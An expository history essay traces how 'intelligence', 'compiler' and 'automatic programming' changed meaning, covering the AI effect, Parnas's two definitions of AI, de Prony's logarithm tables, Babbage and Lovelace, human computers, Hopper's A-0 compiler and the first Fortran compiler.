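# How the meanings of intelligence and self-programming have shifted with each wave of automation

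## What it means for a technical word to shift

Computing has taken much of its vocabulary from human work. Since the 1940s, engineers and journalists have said that machines calculate, program, reason and give expert advice. Many of those machines are no longer described in these terms. One example is the compiler, a program that translates instructions from a language convenient for people into one a machine can execute. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, presented IBM's compiler for the language Fortran at a symposium in England on the "mechanisation of thought processes". Programmers today use compilers constantly and think of them as ordinary tools, not as machines that think.

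### The machines

A program is a sequence of instructions for a computer. The processor, which carries them out, accepts only machine code, which consists of numeric instructions that each perform one small step, such as adding two values or copying a value from one storage place to another. *The history of assembler programs*, a university teaching page, explains that even a program in a modern language ends up as millions of these steps. Backus writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that before 1954 programmers did almost all their work in machine code or in assembly language, which uses short names in place of the numbers. An assembler translates those names into machine code. A compiler does more, because its input can be something like an algebraic formula, and it has to work out which machine steps will compute the result.

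A theorem prover is a program that searches for a formal proof of a mathematical or logical claim. It starts from axioms and applies rules of inference (from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B") until it reaches the claim or runs out of time. Proof assistants such as Lean are related programs, which *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes as checking an argument that somebody has written in a precise computer language.

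An expert system draws conclusions by applying rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, asked a doctor for the patient's age, symptoms, suspected site of infection and laboratory results, then recommended a course of antibiotics. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a paper available on the SWI-Prolog website that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some.

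### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, defines it to include the earlier stage, when machines still fail at the task and people assume it requires intelligence. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving all once served as indicators of human intelligence but fell out of use when machines outdid people at them.

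Some writers use the phrase for something slightly different. AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), an excerpt from a Stanford study panel's 2016 report, describes a cycle in which people get used to a technology, stop considering it AI and move on to a newer one. This cycle concerns what people call the machine, whereas Gonçalves is talking about what they think of the task, and one can change without the other. Klowden and Tao report that good chess stopped counting as a measure of intelligence when engines began to beat masters by mechanically exploring possible moves, yet they still list chess engines and automated theorem provers as AI, of the "good old-fashioned" sort.

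### Four ways to lose a label

The term "AI effect" doesn't specify why people stop applying a word to a machine. They may do so for at least four reasons, and only some of these involve a mistake.

Sometimes a technical word changes meaning. In 1952 the computer pioneer Grace Hopper and her team had a program named A-0 running, and they called it a compiler. The historian Herbert Bruderer, writing in Communications of the ACM, quotes his colleague Paul Ceruzzi, who explains that Hopper meant a program that copied ready-made pieces of code, such as one for a logarithm, from a library into the right places in a main program. The word now refers to translation from a language that people find comfortable, which was not part of Hopper's meaning. The blog post *early compiler history* (2017) accordingly describes A-0 as "a fancy link-loader" rather than a compiler. The label changed because usage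 changed, not because A-0 had been overrated or anyone had learned anything new about it. Usage took time to settle, and Bruderer reports that at a symposium in May 1954 the sense of "compiler" still varied from talk to talk. A word can also come to cover more things. The software engineer David Parnas points out in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in the same magazine, that "robot" began as the name of the almost-human beings in a play by Karel Čapek, and that people now use it for vacuum cleaners.

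Other words were relative from the start, as "modern" is. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, called "automatic programming" a euphemism that had always meant programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. If he is right, the phrase kept a single meaning for forty years, and each system stopped being called automatic programming once it became the normal way to work. "High-level" is also relative, since some early "high-level" languages now look low-level. "Intelligent" may be another such word, though that is much more contentious. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), a behaviour counts as intelligent only while it is both valued and rare. On this view, perfect arithmetic no longer counts as intelligent because it is no longer rare, even though it is as valuable as ever.

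A word can also keep its meaning while people learn that a task needed less than they thought. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by Davis, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Hofstadter thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it went on to lose the match. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in a New York Times story carried by The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now realised that it did not, because a player could bypass deep thinking, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. He seems to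 have changed his belief about chess but not his idea of thought. Davis recalled that the prediction had struck him as far-fetched even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be deceiving him.

Some labels were too broad from the start. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, named one of their early programs the General Problem Solver, or GPS. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that GPS was "a colorless term denoting a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", as quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*. The meaning of "general" had not shifted, since the program had never been very general. McDermott was criticizing programmers' habit of naming code after abilities it had not yet been shown to have, such as calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. His term for such names is the title of *wishful mnemonics* (2023), an online note on the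 subject.

A rough test for telling these cases apart is whether the earlier speaker would have to retract a claim. Hopper would not, because A-0 was a compiler in her sense of the word. Nor would a programmer in 1957 who called Fortran "automatic programming", if the phrase only ever meant "more automatic than what we had". Hofstadter did retract a claim about chess, and anyone who took the name General Problem Solver (GPS) literally would have to retract one about the program. The test is harder to apply to "intelligence" because it depends on what the earlier speaker meant, and many never said.

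### Problems or techniques

Parnas made his remark about automatic programming during the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed American shield against nuclear ballistic missiles. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on its computing and sent eight short essays with his resignation. One addressed the hope that AI would help produce reliable software for the shield. To answer that, he first had to say what AI was, and he found two quite different definitions in common use.

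The first, which he labelled AI-1, is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is the use of heuristic or rule-based programming techniques, in which programmers study human experts, usually by asking them for their rules of thumb, and encode those rules in a program. AI-1 is defined by the problems and AI-2 by the methods, so a program can easily meet one definition but not the other.

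Parnas gave one example of a program that is AI-1 but not AI-2, and one of the reverse. The first is a speech recogniser that uses Bayesian mathematics to calculate which words most probably produced the sounds it received. It is AI-1 because recognising speech used to take a person, but it is not AI-2 because no expert's rules of thumb went into it. The second is a parser generator, which takes a description of a grammar and produces a parser for it. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a text, as every Fortran compiler has to do with the programmer's statements. Computer scientists already had an exact procedure for generating parsers for one family, the precedence grammars, so a generator for that family built from heuristic rules is AI-2 but not AI-1.

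The parser example probably comes from Parnas's own experience. In his later column, he recalls separately asking two eminent colleagues, Newell and Robert Floyd, how to recognise a good topic for a doctoral thesis. Both cited the same thesis, on an AI program that generated parsers, but Newell thought it was good and Floyd thought it was bad. They could have reached these opposite verdicts while agreeing on everything the program did. Newell liked it because it showed AI solving a practical problem. Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, objected that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and said he could prove that older mathematical techniques handled more.

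Parnas wrote that AI-1 has a "sliding meaning". People in the Middle Ages thought that arithmetic required intelligence, but people now recognise it as a mechanical act. Similarly, a program may count as AI-1 today but no longer count once observers see how it works. A sliding definition refers to what people or machines can do at the time of speaking, so what it covers changes as machines improve. A fixed definition, such as that of AI-2, is based on a technique, task or measured result, so what it covers does not depend on when somebody reads it.

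Taken literally, though, AI-1 does not slide. Arithmetic was once a job for human minds alone, so a pocket calculator would always count as AI. The definition slides only if "previously" means "until recently", or if people decide afresh in each period which jobs need intelligence. Klowden and Tao define AI in rather similar terms, as computer tools for increasingly complex cognitive tasks, including many that used to belong to humans alone. They put no time limit on "used to", so chess engines still count. Parnas evidently did have a time limit in mind. But his arithmetic example is also a case of people learning that a task needed less intelligence than they had supposed, so a sliding definition and a corrected belief can be hard to separate even in the passage that introduced the distinction.

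Fixed definitions have a different weakness, which is that people replace them. *AI as IA* (2025) again gives two main meanings of "AI", one of them a set of methods, but the list of methods has grown. It still includes expert systems, and now also machine learning, search, optimisation and probabilistic reasoning, among others. The Bayesian speech recogniser that failed the technique definition in 1985 would pass this one. Each list is fixed, but speakers replaced the older one with the newer and kept the name, so a reader who met only the newer list would have no way of noticing the change.

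### Evidence of a shift

To show that a word's meaning has shifted, a historian needs to compare how people applied it to the same machine at two dates. The earlier evidence has to come from what builders, critics and users wrote at the time, and the later evidence from how people have since used the word for that machine. Comparing the Fortran compiler of 1957 with a current AI coding agent shows how much machines have improved, but very little about how the meaning of "programming" has changed.

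Remarks by two different people at two dates are also weaker evidence of a shift in meaning than they seem, because people disagree at any given date. In the newspaper story about Deep Blue, Simon said that he would call what the machine did thinking, while the philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator. If the only surviving remarks were Simon's, dated 1960, and Searle's, dated 1996, the word would seem to have changed its meaning. In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, Alan Turing wrote that how far people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that one man may see intelligence in a machine where another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, sees none. The most convincing evidence is therefore one person, or one fairly stable group, on record at both dates. Hofstadter on chess comes close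 to this, but only because his 1979 text exists. Without it, his 1996 recollection of what he used to think would be much weaker evidence.

Builders have reasons to overstate what a machine can do, and critics to understate it. A builder's claim is easier to assess when the builder also describes the mechanism and explains what a word like "thinking" is supposed to mean in the same document, as Backus did before he applied that word to machines. A paper's inclusion in a symposium about thought is weaker evidence. It shows that the organisers saw some connection between compilers and thinking, not that anyone believed a compiler thinks. The archive record for Backus's *Automatic programming* includes a 1984 comment that calls the paper significant for presenting Fortran as an "automatic programming system" at such a symposium, so the combination had apparently become notable by then.

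## How calculation stopped counting as intelligence

Calculation is the earliest of these cases, and probably the slowest. Schools had taught it alongside reading and writing since ancient Babylon, and in the early nineteenth century people still saw a gift for it as a sign of mathematical genius. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston dates its demotion from an intellectual to a mechanical activity to between about 1800 and 1970. Her account begins in an office in revolutionary Paris where people calculated by hand with quill pens.

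### De Prony's tables

Engineers, astronomers and navigators once depended on printed tables of logarithms to multiply numbers. They looked up the logarithms of two numbers, added them, and looked up the number whose logarithm was the sum. In the 1790s France was adopting decimal measures, including a right angle of 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, so it needed new trigonometric tables. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of the land-survey office, set out to make them, along with tables of the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000, to fourteen or more decimal places.

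De Prony had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker repeats one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. He recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that he formed three sections of workers. Four or five eminent mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight people who knew mathematical analysis turned the formulas into sums. The third section, which Daston puts at seventy or eighty people, knew only elementary arithmetic. They did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day, and did everything in duplicate to catch errors.

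The workshop may have been much smaller. In *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, Peaucelle (2012) found from the archives that eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators produced the great tables, finishing in March 1795. The office then recalculated them all to find the mistakes, which took until 1798, but never published them. Peaucelle considers the project a failure that de Prony disguised with great skill. History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers* takes its title from the popular story that the calculators were hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work, but with only fifteen calculators, the office could not have employed many of them.

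### A table made by addition

The third section needed so little mathematics because it used the method of differences. The squares of 1 through 6 are enough to show how the method works.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | |
| 6 | 36 | | |

Each first difference is the gap between one square and the next, and each second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next. The second differences are all 2 because the gap between n² and (n+1)² is 2n+1, which grows by 2 whenever n grows by 1.

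Suppose a worker receives only the top row: 1, 3 and 2. Adding 3 to 1 gives the next square, 4, and adding 2 to 3 gives the next first difference, 5. In the following row 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 2 = 7, then 9 + 7 = 16 and 7 + 2 = 9, and so on down to 25 + 11 = 36. The worker never multiplies and doesn't need to know that the numbers are squares, but somebody else has to work out that 1, 3 and 2 are the right starting numbers. A slip in any row also spoils every row below it.

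The same method works for any formula built from whole-number powers, though higher powers need more columns of differences. Logarithms do not follow such a formula exactly, but one can approximate them very closely over a short stretch. According to Peaucelle, de Prony therefore had skilled mathematicians calculate a new starting value every 200 lines, with up to seven orders of differences. The logarithms of the whole numbers needed a thousand of these starting values. The calculators filled in the lines between by addition and subtraction.

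### Babbage's inference

Swade's *Automatic Computation* retells the usual story of the English mathematician Charles Babbage and his friend John Herschel checking astronomical tables in 1821. Two people had worked out the tables separately, and when Babbage saw their errors, he wished that steam had done the job. The next year he proposed replacing workers like de Prony's third section with machinery. His Difference Engine was to hold a value and its differences on columns of toothed wheels and add them as the wheels turned.

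Babbage relied on de Prony's remark that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence. He reasoned that if people could add reliably without thinking, a machine could too. In 1832 he wrote that the third section's work "may almost be termed mechanical", although people had done all of it. The remark deserves some suspicion, because de Prony published it in 1824, some thirty years after the event, and Peaucelle finds that his accounts of the project left out his own failures over the quality of the figures.

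Some people still thought of calculation as intellectual. When the Astronomical Society awarded Babbage its gold medal, Henry Colebrooke praised the engine for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process", in an address printed in 1825. Babbage wrote of mechanism taking over "intellectual labour", and said the analogy with the mind almost forced him to use phrases such as "the engine knows".

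The historian Simon Schaffer (2007), in *OK Computer*, argues that Babbage understood intelligence as a manager would, as memory and foresight, the qualities that a factory owner needed and that Babbage thought his engines displayed. He demonstrated these qualities at parties. In May 1833 he was ready to show a machine that would print even numbers up to 10,000 and then, without anyone touching it, start going up in threes. The jump looked like a miracle to the guests, but Babbage had arranged it beforehand, and he suggested that God might arrange miracles the same way. Lady Byron, who came in June with her daughter Ada, later Countess of Lovelace, wrote that they had seen "the thinking machine (for such it seems)".

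### What Lovelace denied

Babbage's next design, the Analytical Engine, was designed to take instructions from punched cards and choose its next step based on the results so far. The engineer Luigi Menabrea concluded in a published account that the machine was "not a thinking being" but an automaton that followed the laws imposed on it. Lovelace translated his account in 1843 and added long notes. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and could follow analysis, but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

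Lovelace was denying that the engine could discover mathematics for which nobody had given it a procedure. She left open that it could carry out any analysis people could spell out for it, and that the results might be new to them. Babbage's guests did not know that the numbers would jump, but on Lovelace's account the machine had originated nothing, because Babbage had ordered the jump. Alan Turing, who quoted the passage in 1950, replied that machines had sometimes surprised him. But Schaffer reports that Turing granted this reflected his own state of mind and revealed nothing about where the surprise came from.

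Lovelace also wrote that the engine "executes the conceptions of intelligence", which places the intelligence with whoever prepared the cards but doesn't call calculation unintelligent. Her phrase "whatever we know how to order" sets no fixed limit on what a machine can do, because the range grows whenever people learn to specify something new. That growth doesn't change her denial that the engine could originate anything.

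### When computers were people

Babbage completed neither engine, and people went on calculating for a living. They were called "computers", a word that meant a person for most of three centuries, according to *Electric Dreams*, a history of computers in American culture. Edwin Dunkin started as a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen. On his first day he worked from eight in the morning until eight at night, filling in printed forms that broke the calculation of Mercury's position into steps. He eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Daston judges that computing at Greenwich had not yet become "mechanical", either literally or figuratively.

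Reliable calculating machines spread slowly. The French Arithmometer, invented in 1820, was the first to be manufactured successfully, but it came into wide use only in the 1870s. The office of the British Nautical Almanac, which published astronomical tables for navigators, began using machines only in about 1930. Before then, its superintendent could tell one man with a master's degree to "Do the Moon Transit" and expect copy for the printer four or five months later. With the machines, six or seven people shared the task and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. The machine operators were unmarried women on low wages, and preparing their work took up 20 or 30 per cent of the calculation. Even so, the new methods cost at least 20 per cent less.

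The machines did not make the work less demanding. A 1931 French study found that railway clerks had to complete sixteen steps for each machine calculation and stay attentive throughout. Daston points out that psychologists of the period regarded such willed attention to dull tasks as the highest expression of consciousness. The women operating the machines exercised this attention, but calculation gained no prestige from it.

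People who could calculate in their heads also lost prestige. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, stories of childhood calculation had added to the reputations of mathematicians such as Gauss and Ampère. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies, who were by then performing in vaudeville, and compared one of them with cashiers from a Paris department store. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying small numbers, but the prodigy beat all the cashiers on longer ones. Binet concluded that the two prodigies had remarkable memory and attention but were mostly unremarkable otherwise.

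Daston and Schaffer agree about much of this, but not about whether calculating machines came to look intelligent. Schaffer accepts Daston's earlier argument that the low status of the people who computed helped to separate calculation from intelligence, and so made mechanising calculation seem possible. Daston finds that the machines made human calculators look mechanical but did not come to look intelligent themselves. Matthew Jones reached much the same conclusion in his history of calculating machines from Pascal to Babbage, according to Daston's review of the book (Daston 2018). Schaffer thinks that Babbage and his circle did credit the engines with a kind of intelligence. He adds that machines could look intelligent only if the workers who ran them stayed out of sight, in a sentence that Pasquinelli (2018) uses as an epigraph in *Artificial Intelligence, or the Demonization of Mental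 Labor*.

Schaffer and Daston disagree partly because they studied different people. Schaffer's witnesses were designers and drawing-room guests in the 1830s and 1840s, who saw a demonstration but no operators. Daston studied office managers decades later, who had to pay the operators and correct their mistakes, and were understandably less inclined to see a mind in the machine.

### Giant brains

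People in the 1940s called calculating machines brains, which seems odd if calculation had lost its standing by about 1900. Nofre, Priestley and Alberts (2014) trace the habit to the American enthusiasm for robots in the 1930s, when robots were a notable attraction at the world's fairs in Chicago and New York. Writers were already using phrases like "mechanical brain" for punched-card equipment, the same sort of machine the Nautical Almanac office was renting to save money. Daston's conclusion therefore holds better for the people who ran calculating offices than for the public.

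The language spread after the mid-1940s, when Americans learned of the computers built during the war. Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* in 1949, and B. V. Bowden edited *Faster Than Thought* in 1953. Engineers talked this way too. In 1947 George Stibitz, who built computers at Bell Labs, said machines could "understand mathematical language" and compared their self-checking to an animal's sense of its own movements.

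Nofre and colleagues argue that calling a machine a brain was more than a convenient figure of speech. Engineers could diagram the steps of a calculation and show that a person or a machine could carry out each one, as Grace Hopper did in 1952 when she spoke of replacing the human brain as far as possible. But the people who carried out these steps were human computers, most of them women, who did what everyone already called the mechanical part of the work. An engineer could therefore perhaps call a machine a brain in this sense without thinking more highly of arithmetic.

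Other specialists disliked the comparison. Nofre and colleagues report that computer builders and applied mathematicians routinely played it down because they wanted people to see the computer as a passive tool. Hopper joined them in 1954, when she tried to rid a glossary of "the last remaining words of the 'magic brain' class". Two years later the programming specialist Saul Gorn still titled a popular book *The Electronic Brain and What It Can Do*. Hopper is on record at both dates, and her vocabulary changed, but nothing suggests that she had revised her opinion of what the machines did.

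The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who debated the subject with Turing at Manchester in 1949, raised the deeper objection that a machine functions intelligently only with the help of a user, who has to interpret what it does. He also held that nobody can fully specify how the user does this. Better hardware would not have resolved his objection, because it was about the user.

### How machines came to have languages

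The word "language" in "programming language" dates from the years when computers were called giant brains. Nofre and colleagues show that it was at first part of describing the computer as an almost human agent. Arthur Burks, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote of "the language the machine can understand", and "machine language" was in use by January 1947. The language was part of the individual machine, much as its hardware was, so programming meant translating a problem into that machine's language. Stibitz imagined an ideal computer with a mathematician's whole vocabulary, but recognised that it would be complicated and expensive to build.

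By the mid-1950s organisations were buying several different computers and wanted to run the same programs on all of them, so a language that belonged to one machine was now a nuisance. Managers, university teachers and groups of computer users, many from the aircraft industry and the military, began to promote common notations, and borrowed ideas from logic and linguistics to describe them. They were also the main early users of the term "programming language". By 1960, with ALGOL for scientific work and COBOL for business data, people could define and study a language without reference to any particular machine. The word "language" no longer suggested an almost human listener, and programmers today can speak of a computer language without implying that a computer understands anything.

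### Discovery or delegation

Calculation kept its prestige for roughly two centuries after Blaise Pascal built an adding machine in the 1640s and tried to sell it. A simple version of the AI effect predicts that adding should have lost its standing once a machine could do it. But early machines were expensive and unreliable, so they gave people little reason to think less of calculation.

Contempt for calculation, however, is older than any useful calculating machine. Leibniz, in a remark quoted in Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation*, complained that calculation was beneath the dignity of "excellent men" when a peasant with a machine could do it just as accurately. De Prony is a clearer example, because Leibniz already had a machine in mind. De Prony described his workers' methods as "purely mechanical" when they had only pens, and Babbage took the idea of mechanising the work from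 him, so in this case the work was delegated before it was mechanised.

Low pay and low status don't necessarily explain the whole change. Colebrooke was still calling calculation an intellectual process thirty years after de Prony's tables, and the prodigies lost their prestige only towards the end of the century, as machines became common. De Prony's project also showed that a few mathematicians could arrange an enormous calculation so that almost every remaining step was an addition. Someone who had said in 1790 that making a table of logarithms took intelligence would still have been right, because the work of the first two sections required it, but someone who thought that each separate addition took intelligence would have been wrong.

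Even the additions took attention. When people did the sums, a wandering mind led to mistakes, so accuracy was evidence of mental effort. Reliable machines probably changed this in a way that cheap labour could not. By the 1920s, Daston writes, automatic calculation and accurate calculation had become synonymous. The operators were as tired as ever, but a correct total no longer showed that anybody had been thinking about it. It is harder to say how much the operators' low pay contributed to this change. The German almanac office, which employed eleven people with doctorates for similar work, would make a good comparison, but Daston mentions it only as an example of extravagance.

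## The Fortran compiler as automatic programming

Electronic computers took over the additions that human computers had done, but people still had to write the instructions. By the 1950s that work had its own division of labour, a little like de Prony's. *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (Hopper, 1955) described three jobs. An analyst, who might be a mathematician or an engineer, defined the problem and chose a method. A programmer adapted the method to a particular computer and drew detailed flow charts. A coder then turned the charts into a list of machine instructions, which required exact knowledge of the computer and its peculiarities.

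Not every computing centre worked like this. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus remembered programming as a "black art" that involved only a programmer, a problem, a computer and perhaps a small library of routines. Hopper's division is still useful because it shows that she wanted a machine to do the coder's job. She directed programming research for the company that made the UNIVAC, one of the first computers sold commercially.

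### Hopper's compilers

When Hopper (1952) wrote in *The Education of a Computer* of replacing the human brain, she meant a specific part of its work. She drew mathematical problem-solving as a factory process in which the mathematician was in control, the tools were formulas, tables, pencil and paper, and the brain did the arithmetic. The UNIVAC could do the arithmetic instead, but this turned the mathematician into a programmer, and once the novelty had worn off, writing and checking programs was "dull labor" too. Hopper therefore wanted the computer to produce the programs as well, so that the programmer could go back to being a mathematician.

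One of her examples for A-0, her first compiler, was the formula y = e^(−x²) sin cx. The mathematician first had to break it into five operations: square x, find the exponential of minus that square, multiply x by c, take the sine, and multiply the two results. For each operation, the mathematician wrote a short code and the numbers identifying its inputs and outputs. The compiler then found the matching subroutine, a ready-made piece of program, in a library on tape. It copied the subroutine into the new program, changed the addresses inside it to suit its new position, and added instructions to transfer the inputs and outputs. It also recorded where each subroutine had gone, so other parts of the program could jump to it.

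When Hopper wrote that "the compiling routine is the programmer", she was referring to a list of services that were mostly copying, addressing and record-keeping. The mathematician still chose the operations and put them in order. In *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) recalled that programmers who copied a subroutine by hand had to add a number to every address in it, and that they made mistakes in both the adding and the copying. It seemed sensible to give the job to a machine built to do both.

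Hopper also recalled people telling her that a computer could not write a program because it could only do arithmetic and lacked human imagination and dexterity. She answered that the dexterity was in the program a person had written, and that she could make a computer do anything she could completely define. This is close to Lovelace's view of the Analytical Engine, except that Hopper offered it as a reason for optimism. She ended her 1952 paper by crediting the UNIVAC with the mathematical education of a college sophomore and hoping it would soon be a candidate for a graduate degree.

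By 1955 she had a better compiler, A-2, which had produced some finished programs in three minutes, but her claims had become more sober. She said automatic coding might "someday, replace the coder or release him to become a programmer", and could cut the time from flow chart to working program from weeks to minutes. But she also estimated that coding and debugging (finding and correcting mistakes) took only 15 per cent of the time spent preparing a problem. Defining the problem and programming it took the other 85 per cent, and compilers could do neither. They eliminated only "the clerical part of the job". She warned her audience that automatic programming did not mean that anyone could walk up to a computer, say "write my payroll checks" and push a button, which was still in "the science-fiction future".

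The payroll example was topical because two weeks earlier Hopper's group had drafted a proposal for a compiler that would accept business programs written in English words. According to Hopper, managers had rejected an earlier version, saying that computers could not understand English. She replied that she never expected a computer to understand anything, only to compare patterns of bits. To demonstrate this, her team replaced the English words in a sample program with French and then German ones. The managers were alarmed by a computer that seemed to know foreign languages, and she spent four months assuring them that it would use only English.

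### What the phrase covered in 1954

Hopper and many others used "automatic coding" and "automatic programming" almost interchangeably. In 1954 neither phrase implied anything like Fortran. Backus wrote that to many programmers, automatic programming simply meant using short names for operations and storage locations. To others it meant fetching subroutines from a library and filling in the addresses, as A-0 did. The most popular systems were interpreters, which translated each instruction and carried it out immediately, then translated it again whenever the program repeated it. An interpreter made a computer behave like a different one that was easier to program.

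The larger systems of this kind made computers run five to ten times slower. Most of the lost time went on floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers in a form like scientific notation, with the position of the decimal point stored separately. The computers of the early 1950s generally had no circuits for this, so a subroutine had to do it in many small steps. This was so slow that nobody noticed any time a system also wasted on repeating steps or finding numbers in memory. IBM's new 704 had floating-point circuits that were about ten times as fast, which would make any other waste noticeable.

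Slow systems had convinced many programmers that a machine could not write an efficient program, and exaggerated publicity added to their doubts. Some promoters had said that their systems had almost human abilities to understand what users wanted, but users found "a complex, exception-ridden performer of clerical tasks". In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues toured the country to describe Fortran to customers waiting for a 704. The listeners were mostly sceptical and had few suggestions. Backus thought this was because they had already heard too many glowing descriptions of such systems.

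He also blamed professional pride. Programmers had come to see themselves as a "priesthood", he wrote, and did not want anyone making their work easy enough for outsiders. Some evidence from the time supports this. In a 1954 paper, J. H. Brown and John Carr reported that many professionals strongly opposed even letting people enter numbers in decimal. Still, Backus had an obvious interest in a story where doubters were proved wrong, and his memory could fail him. For years he told people that Fortran had taken its algebraic notation from a system by J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT, but a letter he had written in May 1954 later showed him that his group had planned to use such notation before hearing of that work.

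### From a formula to machine code

Backus had proposed the project in late 1953 for economic reasons. Programmers cost a computing centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the machine's time. His group thought the language was fairly easy to design. The translator, as they then called the compiler, was the hard part because nobody would use it unless its output ran almost as fast as a good coder's work.

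One of the examples in Backus's 1958 paper is a formula for a root of a quadratic equation, which takes a single Fortran statement:

    ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A

An asterisk means multiplication, two asterisks mean "to the power of", and SQRTF is a square-root routine. The equals sign is an order to work out the value on the right and store it under the name on the left. In outline, the machine code has to do the following:

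1. Divide B by 2 and keep the result.
2. Multiply that result by itself.
3. Multiply A by C, and subtract the product from the square.
4. Take the square root.
5. Subtract the result of step 1.
6. Divide by A and store the answer as ROOT.

B/2.0 appears twice in the formula, but the translator produced code that calculated it only once. It also computed the square by ordinary multiplication, because the general routine for powers took longer.

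Loops were more difficult. A DO statement repeats the statements that follow it, down to one that the programmer has numbered. Suppose a program has to add up the third row of a table called A, which has 20 rows and 20 columns, and that SUM starts at zero:

    DO 2 J = 1, 20
    2 SUM = SUM + A(3,J)

The machine carries out statement 2 with J equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 20, and each time it has to find the right entry in memory. Fortran stored tables one column after another, so the entry in row 3 and column J is 2 + 20 × (J − 1) places from the first entry. A simple translator would produce code that repeated this calculation, including the multiplication, on every pass. A good coder would notice that each entry in the row is 20 places beyond the last and just add 20. Fortran's translator also produced the faster version if a DO statement controlled the changing number.

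In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, Backus explained what each of the compiler's six sections did. Section 1 read the program, translated the formulas and stored everything else in tables. Section 2 worked out the loops and the positions of array entries. To keep this manageable, it produced code for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers, the counters a processor uses to step through memory, although the real 704 had three. Section 3 merged the results, and section 4 simulated running the program to estimate how often it would repeat each part. Section 5 used these estimates to fit the code to three registers with as little copying to and from memory as possible. Section 6 assembled the finished machine code.

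When the team began to see the compiler's output in 1956, they sometimes thought it had made an error because it had rearranged a calculation so thoroughly. After studying the code, they would realise it was correct. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one program and many, scattered over different places, in another. Backus wrote that these changes made programs efficient in ways the team would not have thought of as programmers themselves.

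He added that whoever had written a section could explain what it had done. The surprise probably came from how the sections combined, since a few people had written each one separately and nobody had worked through the whole process by hand. The output was good evidence against the sceptical programmers' claim that no set of rules could match a skilled coder. Lovelace could still have said that the translator originated nothing, because people had supplied every rule.

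### The promise and the figures

In a preliminary report circulated in November 1954, Backus's group wrote that Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". They thought the translator was about six months from completion, and continued to think so for two years, until they distributed it in April 1957. An early copy reached a Westinghouse laboratory as an unlabelled box of about 2,000 punched cards. The staff guessed what it was, fed it into their 704 and tried a test program. The translator reported a missing comma. They added the comma, ran the program and got 28 pages of results, correct apart from some layout errors.

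Debugging did not go away, and Backus later called the group "hopelessly optimistic" about it. The first version was poor at detecting users' mistakes, and the translator had many bugs of its own, which users reported by letter, telephone and telegram until late that summer. Whether Fortran eliminated coding depends on what "coding" means. If it means the work of Hopper's coder, Fortran largely eliminated it for its users, who no longer wrote out machine instructions. But they still had to write Fortran, which programmers today would call coding.

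Most of the figures for Fortran's early success come from Backus's 1958 paper. The translator had about 25,000 instructions and took about 18 person-years of work over two and a half years. Much of that effort went into making the compiled programs fast. Alan Perlis, whose group had written a simpler compiler for a smaller IBM machine, used to ask in talks why Fortran had taken 25 person-years when one of his students had written a compiler in a summer. This annoyed Backus because the simpler compiler did not try to produce fast programs.

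By 1958 some sixty installations, with 66 machines between them, were equipped to use Fortran. Recent user reports indicated that it was producing more than half of those machines' instructions, though Backus said in his summary only that this was "thought" to be so. A survey of 26 installations that April is firmer evidence. Over half used Fortran for more than half of their problems, and many used it for 80 per cent or more of their work. These figures measure how much people used the translator, not how much of the thinking behind a program it had taken over.

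The cost figure is based on narrower evidence, the records of one firm. Backus used the Service Bureau Corporation, which did a lot of programming under contract, because most installations could not say accurately what their programming cost. Its average cost per debugged instruction was about a quarter as much with Fortran as with symbolic machine language. The average covered different jobs, and the firm may have used Fortran for the ones best suited to it. Measuring cost per instruction would also make a compiler look better if it produced needlessly long programs, but Backus reported that Fortran's programs were about as long as a coder's and ran at about the same speed.

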